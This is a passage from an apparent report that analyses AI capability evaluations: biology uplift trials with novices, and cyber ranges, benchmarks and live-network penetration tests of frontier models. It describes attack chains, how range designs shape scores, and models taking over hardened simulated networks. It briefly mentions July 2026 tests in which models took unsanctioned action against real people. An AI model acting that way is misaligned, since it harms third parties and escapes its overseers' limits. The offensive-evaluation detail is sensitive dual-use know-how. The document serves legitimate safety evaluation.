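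Novices' poor use of the models also lowered scores in on-screen tests, where the models did better alone. It can therefore explain the gap between on-screen and laboratory results only if it was worse in the laboratory. That seems likely, because a novice in an on-screen test can paste a well-formed question into the model, while a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong and then describe it. Neither trial measured this difference directly.

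### Tacit knowledge

The best-known explanation is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to convey in text and that people acquire by doing a task or watching someone skilled. This explanation fits the high rating for YouTube, where a novice can watch someone's hands. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, infers from the contrast between the two trials that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

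The bench trial results are more mixed. Growing cells takes sterile technique and a trained eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet-only group managed it, close to the 53% that Hong and colleagues had assumed when planning the trial. For assembling DNA, they had assumed 58.5% but saw 18%, even though the task starts with working out which materials to combine and how, which people can do at a computer.

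In November 2026, researchers from the non-profit SecureBio and the think tank RAND reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from this task (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The original analysis had credited 56 of the 77 people with choosing the correct materials, but many of them had requested several options, only some of which were right. Only 29 people used an approach in their final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

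Of the 77 people, 17 never requested materials, 31 took an unworkable plan to the bench, 17 failed with a workable plan, and 12 succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of the 29 people with a workable plan), whereas the original coding implied 21%. The higher figure may be too high, because people who chose a good plan may also have been more careful at the bench.

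These counts come closer than anything else in the two trials to changing only one dimension, because the people, the models and the task stay the same. If the test had stopped at the plan, 29 of 77 people (38%) would have passed, compared with 16% in the physical test. (The pass rate in a pure paper test might have been slightly lower, since some people may have corrected their plans after a failed attempt.) In a loosely marked paper test that accepted anyone whose list included the right materials, 73% would have passed. So the physical work lowered the pass rate by 22 percentage points, or more than half, but stricter marking of the paper stage lowered it by 35 points.

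That is an effect on the AI group's level of success. Estimating the effect on uplift would require the same count for the internet-only group.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models often gave wrong advice about the plan and performed poorly when prompts were badly written. These findings suggest that the contrast between digital and physical work is too simple. The same generation of models raised novices' scores from 0.167 to 0.778 on one of Zhang and colleagues' coding tasks, which involved DNA fragments, but failed to help with a different digital DNA problem. The evaluators' choice of tasks may matter as much as whether those tasks are digital or physical.

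Using a robot can remove most of the need for manual skill from a physical test. In one check in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biological tasks for AI agents, a model directed a laboratory robot through a routine DNA assembly with a commercial kit. A human assistant supplied the manufacturer's instructions and photographs of the robot's work surface, and the model had to calculate how much of each liquid to transfer. Such a test still involves real chemistry, but a novice's poor technique is unlikely to spoil the result, so a failure would be stronger evidence of a problem with the model's instructions.

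In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) point out that people use "tacit knowledge" for any know-how an experiment needs, and they warn biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience as a protection. The reanalysis partly supports this warning, because part of what looked like missing hand skill was bad advice, which better models can fix. But it does not show that hand skill is unimportant, since seventeen people with a workable plan still failed, and most people failed to produce the harmless virus.

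A future trial could separate these explanations by giving half of each group a verified plan. If AI made no difference among people with a verified plan, the remaining obstacle would be a lack of physical skill or of help at the bench that the models could not provide. If AI helped only people without a verified plan, it would be useful mostly for planning.

### What a mid-2025 result says about late 2026

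Luca Righetti, the trial's other senior author, calls the trial a mid-2025 snapshot in an essay for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. He adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials over- or underestimate real-world effects. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, which made some things easier than they would be in reality. They also could not study the tasks outside the sessions or ask anyone for advice, which made other things harder.

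Models have improved since then. Hindustan Times reported that by May 2026 the latest ones scored 55% to 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test without human help. That is about twice what novices with AI had scored. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, RAND, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks that may bear on real-world risk. More directly, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make the consequential mistakes the team found in the trial's transcripts.

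If everyone in the AI group who requested materials had received a workable plan and then succeeded at the 41% rate, roughly 25 of the 77 would have assembled the DNA, or 32%, compared with 18% in the internet-only group. A lower success rate at the bench would shrink the difference, and better help with troubleshooting would widen it.

The 2026 review lists two earlier on-screen studies, one by OpenAI with GPT-4 and one by RAND, in which people with AI were not significantly better at planning biological attacks than people without it. Later on-screen trials found large effects. The tasks and participants differed, so better models may not be the whole reason for the change, but anyone who assumed the early results would last would have been wrong within about two years.

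Newer tests cover more of the work surrounding lab experiments, though still mostly on a computer. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. GPT-6 Astra did better on these tasks than its predecessor but still fell short in some areas. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) runs models' DNA-assembly plans through a simulator, and its developers caution that it does not directly measure whether models improve results at the bench.

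Companies' recent human trials also test planning. Anthropic ran two uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection describes a small trial of whether its Beam model helps novices plan a virus reconstruction more than Kimi K3 does. Reflection found no statistically significant difference and concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. That conclusion goes too far, because a small trial can easily miss a difference and two models that help equally may both help a lot. Reflection writes that its laboratory trials are at an early stage. No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have been published by early December 2026.

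According to a September 2026 review by MCNAIR, Anthropic already assumes, when deciding on safeguards, that several of its models can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and use known biological or chemical weapons. This assumption does not conflict with the bench trial, which tested older models on harmless tasks.

A repeat of the trial could change risk estimates considerably. Righetti reports that the original result led several experts and forecasters to lower their estimates somewhat. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double.

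The trial's internet-only result should stay useful longest, because the 6.6% completion rate without AI should change more slowly than the 5.2% rate with AI, which was measured with models that are now well over a year old. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about what novices could do without AI. With a 6.6% baseline, a repeat trial would need about 100 people per group to reliably detect a tripling of the completion rate, and more than 300 per group to detect a doubling.

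## Does a more faithful computer network change the estimate?

In biology, moving from computer-based tests to laboratory work is a large step. Cyberattacks already take place on computers, so evaluators can approach real conditions gradually, from single exercises to a small simulated company network, a better-protected one, a copy of a working system and finally a live network. Researchers have tested models at every level, but they have rarely run the same model with the same scaffold and budget at two of them. Most differences in results between levels therefore combine the effect of the network with the effect of a different model, scaffold or budget.

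### From single exercises to a small company

AISI's single exercises each test one skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. They come in four grades. The easiest suit someone like a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest usually take a specialist with more than ten years' experience. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded in 73% of its attempts at the hardest grade. No model had succeeded at that grade before April 2025.

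The Last Ones, the 32-step range with about 20 machines, combines such skills. The attacker starts with access to a simulated corporate network and must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), this involves exploring the network, breaking into machines, stealing passwords and using them to reach other machines, and the 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

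A full solution requires every step to work, so the fall from 73% to three in ten does not mean that each step on the range is harder than an expert exercise. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent of one another, a model would need a success rate of about 96% on each step to finish three times in ten, and about 98% to finish six times in ten. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry them, but the arithmetic shows how a small gain in reliability on each step can greatly raise the rate of full solutions.

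AISI soon saw a rise of that size. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. This rise is weak evidence by itself, because chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally capable.

The newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time, in three of ten attempts. No model had solved it before. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, for which *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* lists seven steps. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way to the industrial equipment, so AISI warned that its failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking such equipment.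 A range that simulates an industrial attack can therefore mostly measure how well a model handles office IT.

By July 2026 the range was close to saturation for the leading models. UK AISI and CAISI reported that the most capable American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps, and that the best two solved The Last Ones in six and seven of ten attempts. AISI had predicted in April that environments without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models.

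The two formats did not clearly rank the strongest models differently. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* covers AISI's first results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model scored 71.4% on the expert exercises, compared with 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, but it solved The Last Ones twice in ten attempts, compared with three times for Mythos Preview. Both gaps are too small to establish an order, and AISI later credited GPT-5.5 with three solutions.

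For some decisions a single success is enough, while for others it matters how often a model succeeds. AISI concluded from three successes in ten attempts that Claude Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. AISI and CAISI drew nearly the same conclusion about Kimi K3 from one success in ten. Both models meet a threshold that requires only one success. They may fall on different sides of a threshold for reliability, though a criminal who can attack many companies cheaply has little need of a reliable model.

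### Open-weight models lag further on the range

The network seems to matter more when evaluators compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. AISI tested two leading open models in mid-2026 and looked for closed models that performed about as well.

| Open model | On single exercises | On The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
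| GLM-5.2 | level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

GLM-5.2 tied with Claude Opus 4.6 on the exercises but fell behind it on the range, averaging 11 steps to Opus's 16. DeepSeek V4-Pro dropped further, matching Claude Opus 4.5 on the exercises but doing worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the leading models for cyber tasks. An evaluator who had only the exercises would have overestimated how close both open models were to the frontier at long attacks.

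AISI treats the range result as the weaker of the two because it has far fewer ranges than exercises. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Because the route is fixed, a model that cannot pass one obstacle cannot attempt the later steps, even those it could complete, so the size of the gap depends partly on where the designers put that obstacle. AISI also cannot tell from the step counts whether a stalled model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. AISI reports that its other ranges gave broadly similar results.

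Kimi K3's estimated lag on this range depends on the measure used. The model came out in July 2026 and averaged 17 steps, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, which suggests a lag of five months. But it also finished the whole range once, and by that measure the lag is only about three months from the announcement of the first model to do so.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model, so AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare. A lag of seven months would give them nearly twice as long as a lag of four. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used a lag of four to six months when he predicted that open models would match GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities during 2027. Defenders who plan around the estimate from the single exercises will prepare sooner. If the range's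 estimate turns out to be right, they will have prepared too early, which is probably less harmful than preparing too late.

### A hardened network with no planted path

In December 2026 AISI published its results from Zero Energy, a range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its security design.

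The simulated company runs three separate installations of Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many firms use to manage accounts and permissions. One is for the offices, one for network management, and one for the research department. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and each machine runs software that blocks suspicious programs. A model starts on an attack machine connected to this network, with no account in any of the three installations. To succeed, it must recover a scrambled form of the research department's main administrator password, which gives control of that department's Windows machines. AISI gave the models this goal and no further guidance.

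Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut its twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The Wilson intervals for the success rates start at 76% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 74% for GPT-6 Astra, so luck alone does not explain either model's results.

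The two models differ in time and cost, although their success rates don't distinguish them. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and \$168 in tokens per run, compared with 42.6 hours and \$429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about \$50.

On Zero Energy, the models also had to do research, which none of AISI's earlier ranges had produced, according to Help Net Security. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. On The Last Ones, the designers had laid a route from start to finish, so a model mainly had to recognise known weaknesses in the right order. A more realistic network can lower an estimate because it is harder, but it can also raise one by revealing an ability that a model didn't need on an easier network.

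### A near-tie that disappeared

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is more surprising given how well it did on simpler tests. Irregular found that Sol averaged 94% on isolated network-attack challenges, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. On evasion tests, they scored almost the same, 51% and 52%. From these scores alone, one would have expected Sol to solve Zero Energy at least sometimes.

Astra was also ahead on the simpler network-attack challenges, but by only six points, whereas on the more faithful network it always succeeded and the other model never did. The gap on the simpler challenges was probably small because both models were near the maximum score. AISI and CAISI's July results on The Last Ones could have the same problem, since the best American models got within four steps of the end on average. The two institutes did not name those models, so it is unclear whether Sol was one of them.

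The move to Zero Energy may also change whether Sol would be restricted. A rule that restricts any model scoring above 90% on isolated network attacks would cover Sol, but a rule based on taking over a hardened network would not. Neither rule is obviously the right one. Haigh thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks, and the simpler test could well be the better guide for a company with poor security.

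It is harder to say how much of Sol's failure comes from Zero Energy's protections. Zero Energy also differs from the simpler tests in its network layout, its goal and its lack of a planted route. AISI could separate the effects of the protections and the missing route by running Sol on two copies of Zero Energy, one with the protections removed and one with the protections kept and a planted route added. If Sol still failed on the unprotected copy, its problem would be finding a route that had not been planted for it.

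"Hardened" can also describe very different levels of security. GPT-6 Astra took over Zero Energy in every completed run, yet Irregular writes that the abilities it saw in the same model "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible, since the targets, goals and budgets all differed. But they make it hard to apply a definition such as OpenAI's Critical level, which refers to hardened real-world systems without specifying how hardened they must be. The same model can meet the definition on one reading and not on another.

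### How an imperfect copy makes the target easier

A mostly accurate copy of a network can still be easier to attack than the original because of a few details. The most important detail in Zero Energy was the misconfigured router, which let a model bypass the outer machines by making its connections look as if they came from inside the network. AISI described this as an unintended position of "assumed compromise", though the models still had no login credentials.

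The consequence is easy to put as a formula:

$$P(\text{takeover from outside}) = P(\text{entry}) \times P(\text{takeover} \mid \text{entry})$$

AISI meant to test the whole attack but came closer to measuring how often a model succeeds once it is inside the network. If a model could get in from outside one time in four, it would complete the whole attack only 25% of the time, even if it always succeeded once inside. The success rate from inside is the relevant one for an employee who turns against the company or a criminal who has bought a working password. AISI plans to test attacks starting from both outside and inside in the next version of the range.

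AISI switched off the Windows protection, Credential Guard, for a different reason. Credential Guard uses virtualisation (running one computer system inside another) to keep login secrets where other software on the machine cannot read them. The machines in a cyber range are usually virtual already, and running a virtual compartment inside a virtual machine did not work well. The copy therefore lacked a defence it was meant to have because of how it was built. This matters most for attacks that rely on secrets left on ordinary machines.

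The software patches on the range dated from before September 2026, which leaves any weakness fixed since then open to attack. This may be quite realistic, since many companies are months behind with their patches. Real companies misconfigure routers too, but the misconfigured router was still a flaw in the test because AISI had not intended it and reported the result with that caveat.

Two other gaps could make the range either easier or harder to attack than a real network. Zero Energy has no cloud services, although most organisations now rely on outside providers to check logins, and AISI itself calls a network held entirely on a company's own premises unusual. A good provider adds security checks that an attacker would have to defeat, but a cloud platform also has complicated permissions that people often get wrong. The range also has no real users. Employees are the most common victims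 of attackers and may reuse a password or open a bad attachment, but they can also notice something odd and report it.

AISI also gave models no internet access during the Zero Energy runs. In the July 2026 tests that led to unsanctioned action against real people, AISI had given models access to the open internet because a capable human attacker would have it. Working offline probably lowered the estimate, since the models could not look up recently published weaknesses or download tools, but it did not stop either Astra model.

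GPT-5.6 Sol presumably faced the same router and the same missing protection. If so, the flaws may explain why the Astra models succeeded so reliably. But they do not explain why Sol failed, unless only the Astra models found the way past the outer machines, which would itself be a sign of skill.

### A copy of a working cloud platform

AISI has tested models on the kind of system that Zero Energy lacks. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes a test of AISI's own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. Over two weeks, AISI's engineers and security staff attacked a staging copy, where developers try out changes before users get them. The copy had no real users or data, but it had the same detection systems as the live platform, and the weaknesses found in it also applied to the live platform. The assumed attacker already had an ordinary researcher's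 access and wanted to reach other researchers' data.

The team used models in three ways: a coding agent only read the platform's source code and reported problems, a model attacked the running copy by itself, and a security researcher steered the model and approved every action. Reading the code produced the most reports of serious problems, but an experienced engineer found that many were less serious than the model had rated them or could not be exploited. Some concerned deliberate design choices, and in others another part of the system already blocked the attack.

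Because the platform was the same throughout, this is one of the more direct comparisons between a simple test and a realistic one. An evaluation that counted reports of serious vulnerabilities based on the code alone would have made the platform look less secure, and the model more dangerous, than they were. On a running system, a model can test whether an attack works.

Both methods that used the running copy found a real weakness that nobody at AISI had known about. It let an ordinary user get into other people's work and data through a chain of five independent steps. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it using under £150 of tokens, and the entire project used less than £1,000 of tokens.

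A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, while a more advanced system correctly marked some of its aggressive behaviour as unusual, such as repeated attempts to take on other identities. The Last Ones has no monitoring tools, so a model's score there cannot reflect how conspicuous its attack is.

The case study is good evidence that current models can find a route through a real cloud system that nobody planted. AISI doesn't report how many attempts failed, however, so we can't calculate a success rate. The study also covers only one platform, so it provides little evidence of how often the models would succeed on another.

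### Real government code

The British Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly hackathons in which staff from nine organisations used leading models to search the government's public code for weaknesses. They reported 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. Some were critical, including one that could have let an outsider run commands on the system that builds a government service. All the critical weaknesses have since been fixed, and the government saw no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

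The count includes problems that the departments already knew about and had contained by other means, and the £13,000 excludes the time of the people who ran the sessions and checked the results. More importantly, the participants searched code rather than attacking live networks. The code was real, but the task was narrower than on The Last Ones, where a model has to use each weakness to reach the next machine. In that respect the trial is closer to the exercises than to a real intrusion.

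The Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that how people used a model mattered more than which model they chose, and that many leading and near-leading models were about equally good at scanning code. On the Zero Energy range, the result depended on the choice of model. The two findings are compatible because in the hackathons people split the work into small pieces, passed each piece through several stages of checking and investigated the important findings themselves. This removed the long stretches of independent work in which models differ most, so real material alone doesn't separate strong models from weaker ones.

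### Ten professionals and a university network

The closest published comparison to a real attack took place on a live network. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten security professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in use. Each participant received an account with a student's permissions. The professionals earned \$2,000 for at least ten hours of work. ARTEMIS, an agent the researchers had built for the study, ran for 16 hours, but they scored only the first ten to keep the comparison fair.

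ARTEMIS consists of a supervising model, a changing group of helper agents that can work in parallel, and a module that checks findings before submission. Each valid finding earned points for severity and technical difficulty. The better of two versions of ARTEMIS scored 95.2 points and came second overall, behind one of the ten professionals, who scored 111.4. The other version, which used only GPT-5, scored 53.2 and beat five of the ten.

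Lin and colleagues also reported scores on Cybench, a benchmark of capture-the-flag tasks, so readers can compare the same combinations of model and scaffold in two very different environments.

| Scaffold and model | Cybench success rate | Points on the live network |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 |

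On Cybench, ARTEMIS scored only slightly higher than CyAgent, a simpler existing scaffold, when both used GPT-5. Lin and colleagues attributed the difference to chance. On the live network, ARTEMIS earned 2.7 times as many points as CyAgent. An evaluator with only the Cybench results would have concluded that the scaffold made no difference.

A capture-the-flag task ends when the agent finds the flag. A live network of 8,000 machines has no such endpoint, so the agent has to decide whether to keep looking. CyAgent declared itself finished in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS could take notes, summarise its progress and carry on. This ability to keep working helped on the live network, but the capture-the-flag exercises could not measure it.

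The table also contains a possible reversal in the ranking of two models. With CyAgent, GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 by 11 points on Cybench but lost to it by about 4 on the live network. However, each combination ran only once on the network, and the researchers took Sonnet's Cybench score from a public leaderboard, so this is only a hint that the network affects rankings. Lin and colleagues say their samples were too small for statistical tests.

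Claude Code and another agent scored nothing because they refused the task. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models without any refusals, so the other two agents' zeros would be a poor estimate of what their models could do.

### Old machines, screens and too many doors

The live network was also untidy in ways that Zero Energy is not, which both hindered and helped the agents. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness in a tool for controlling Windows machines remotely through a web page. ARTEMIS, which had trouble with graphical interfaces, reported some minor faults in the same tool and moved on. But on an old server, the encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not open the page. The professionals gave up, while both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line.

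A test on a tidy simulated network would have missed both effects. ARTEMIS would have looked stronger on a range with only command-line targets, and the one case where it beat every professional would not have appeared if all the machines had been up to date. Assuming that clutter makes an attack, say, 20% harder would not correct for this, because the effect depends on whether the clutter suits the attacker.

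The size of the network also matters. The researchers gave ARTEMIS hints of varying strength about four weaknesses that professionals had found and it had missed. With hints, it found all four at least once. They concluded that recognising where a weakness might be was much harder for the agent than exploiting it. A range with 20 machines and a planted route removes much of that harder work, because there are few places to look and the designers guarantee that a route exists. The agents used models from 2025, and newer ones may search far better, as the results on Zero Energy suggest.

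ARTEMIS was also wrong about its own success more often than the professionals were. Eighteen percent of the submissions from its better version and 45% of those from its GPT-5 version were invalid, while eight of the ten professionals submitted nothing invalid. In one case, it treated a login as successful when the server had returned it to the login page. On a range, a false success like this wastes only some tokens, because the scoring program ignores it. In a real intrusion, it wastes time and may create noise that defenders notice.

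Using a live network made the machines in this test real, but it didn't make the other conditions realistic. The test was easier than a real attack because the university's IT staff knew about it and manually approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked. It was also harder in one respect, because participants had only ten hours for work that usually takes one to two weeks.

### Do the real systems confirm the ranges?

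Two results support the main qualitative finding. On AISI's cloud platform, models built a five-step attack through a system that nobody had prepared for them, and AISI notes that this takes skills similar to those its ranges measure. On the university network, an agent performed comparably to professionals. Neither result would make sense if success on ranges depended entirely on planted routes.

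Studies of real systems do not confirm the numbers, because none has produced a result comparable to three solutions in ten on The Last Ones or 12 in 12 on Zero Energy. Lin and colleagues awarded points for separate weaknesses, the government counted findings, and AISI described a chain. None of them measured how often a model takes over a whole organisation from a fixed starting point, which would be hard to justify doing to a live organisation.

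Lin and colleagues point out that criminals were already using AI successfully when leading models scored around 50% or below on the main cyber benchmarks, and they infer that the benchmarks leave out important parts of real attacks. This inference is weaker than it looks because a criminal who uses AI also brings skills, stolen passwords and patience, while a benchmark measures the model by itself. The benchmark scores and the reports of successful attacks could both be accurate.

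For now, applying results from ranges to real companies depends on expert judgement. Haigh considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without human help, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. He does not say how large that share is.

A better estimate would require testing an agent on both a network and a copy of it. Lin and colleagues propose building runnable replicas of live environments so that others can repeat tests run on the originals. Researchers could then give the same agent the same starting access and ten hours on each, and count the weaknesses it found on both. If the results agreed well, they could use the replica to test the longer and more destructive attacks that no university would allow on its own machines.

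## Does the choice of tasks change the estimate?

An evaluator can copy a company's network exactly and still set a task that no real attacker faces. Suppose the evaluator copies every machine at the furniture wholesaler, then tells the model to read a particular file by exploiting a flaw in the order form on one server. The model has been told that a weakness exists and where to look, so it never has to decide whether a target is worth more time. A criminal who wants the customer database starts with only the company's name and has to work out the rest. The model also has a precise goal, and a program will check the result. If the flaw is old, somebody has probably published instructions for exploiting it.

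These simplifications usually make a task easier, but a narrow task can also be harder than the real one. Irregular designs some of its challenges to rule out alternative solutions, such as logging in with stolen credentials, so that they measure only the skill of finding and exploiting flaws, whereas real attackers use any route that works. An agent run by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues took over 11 of the roughly 20 machines on a simulated company network by finding default or reused passwords, without exploiting any software flaws. A model that did badly on Irregular's challenges might still have succeeded on that network.

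### Knowing that a weakness exists

In *CyberGym*, a benchmark of 1,507 real flaws in 188 software projects, the agent receives a program's code and a written description of a flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. The best agents succeeded about 20% of the time when the benchmark came out in June 2025. According to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, Claude Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies now report more than 90%. These scores don't measure how often a model would find the flaw without the description. *BountyBench* (2025), which uses 40 real bug bounties (rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws), has separate tasks for detecting a flaw, exploiting it and patching it.

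In *PACEbench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) object more generally to what they call the "presumption of guilt", the assumption that every target is vulnerable. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model that spends two hours on a vulnerable machine breaks in 60% of the time. On a network where only one of 20 machines is vulnerable, a model with ten hours can try five. If it picks them at random, its chance of success is 5/20 × 0.6, or 15%. A model that could spot the vulnerable machine at once would still succeed about 60% of the time. A test consisting of one vulnerable machine would give both models the same score.

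PACEbench (October 2025) removes the assumption in stages. The first stage uses 17 publicly documented flaws, each alone on one machine. In the second, the agent faces several machines without knowing how many are vulnerable, and some networks include fully patched ones. The third requires chained attacks, in which the agent can reach some machines only through others it has already taken over. In the last stage, a firewall protects the target, and no model got past it. Each model had five attempts at a task, and one success counted as solving it.

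| Model | One vulnerable machine | Several machines | Chained attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 26% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 21% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 29% | 16% | 7% |

Three open-weight models scored zero on everything beyond the single machines. (The table omits GPT-5-mini because its published stage scores do not add up to its published total.)

One strength of the comparison is that the same flaws appear in nearly the same proportions at each of these stages, but the comparison is small. Claude's scores correspond to 7 of 17 flags on single machines and 5 of 19 on the mixed networks, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. Claude did no worse on the chained attacks than on the mixed networks, although Liu and colleagues describe a further drop.

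It is also doubtful that patched machines caused the fall. Liu and colleagues say that these machines severely degraded the agents' ability to choose targets. But their example is a flaw that several models could exploit in isolation and none could exploit on a mixed network, and that network has three vulnerable machines and no patched ones. Only two of the seven mixed networks contain any patched machines. Their objection to the presumption of guilt is sound, but their experiment provides little evidence of how much the presumption inflates a score.

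Researchers concluded that the models available at the time did not yet pose a general hacking threat. That conclusion no longer holds, because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have taken over Zero Energy without being told which machines were vulnerable.

### Real products with no planted flaws

Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, released in June 2026, has no planted flaws and gives the model no hints about where to look. The targets include phones, databases, hosted services and networks with their usual protections. A challenge might give the model control of an ordinary phone app and ask it to copy a file from the phone's Downloads folder. The tasks are more realistic only in part, because the goal is still precise and the model usually proves success by recovering a hidden value.

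When a challenge has no planted flaw, nobody knows beforehand how hard it is. Irregular predicts the difficulty from features such as the programming language, how closely other researchers have examined the code, and how many steps an attack will probably take. It sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. It also records partial progress. For example, a web browser should not be able to tell which other apps are on a phone, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's limits, even if it never reaches the goal.

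GPT-6 Astra's September results look very different depending on the tasks. The figures for the real products are the share of challenges solved, and the other figures are average success rates.

| Irregular's tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Isolated vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
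| Real products (FrontierCyber) | 15% | 38% |

GPT-6 Astra is ahead in every row, so the choice of tasks does not change the order of the two models. It does change their scores a great deal. The gap between the models is small on the isolated tasks, but on real products GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol. Several conditions change between the rows, including the targets and the length of the attack, so the table does not show how much of the fall in scores comes from the absence of planted flaws.

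Part of the fall comes from having to combine skills. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes the multi-stage scenarios, reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put them in order, choose between branches or recover from their own mistakes. This evidence suggests that single-task tests overestimate the risk, because they hide these failures and make models look more capable than they are. Irregular instead concludes that such tests underestimate the risk.

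The 38% is hard to interpret because some of the challenges may have no solution. A perfect attacker could score 100% if every challenge had a planted flaw, but nobody can guarantee that an up-to-date phone has a workable attack. If only half of the challenges had one, GPT-6 Astra would have solved 76% of the solvable ones. Successes are much clearer evidence than failures here. GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system that let it run commands on the server, and it cannot have remembered that from a published solution.

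Below the Elite level, predicted difficulty is a poor guide to which challenges the models can solve. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, which fits the predictions. Irregular warns that a single prediction can be wrong and recommends reading results across the whole suite.

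Real products also change as vendors fix flaws and researchers publish them, so Irregular compares models only on the same snapshot of the benchmark at the same time. As Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* explains, a model tested in September might beat one tested in June only because the tasks had become easier.

### Messy work and automatic marking

The best evidence on automatic marking comes from software development, where researchers can have both a program and a person mark the same work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects, and its code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and judged that none was good enough to accept unchanged. Most lacked proper tests or documentation. Only four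 of the 15 had passed the automatic tests, though, so the true acceptance rate for passing solutions could be as high as about half.

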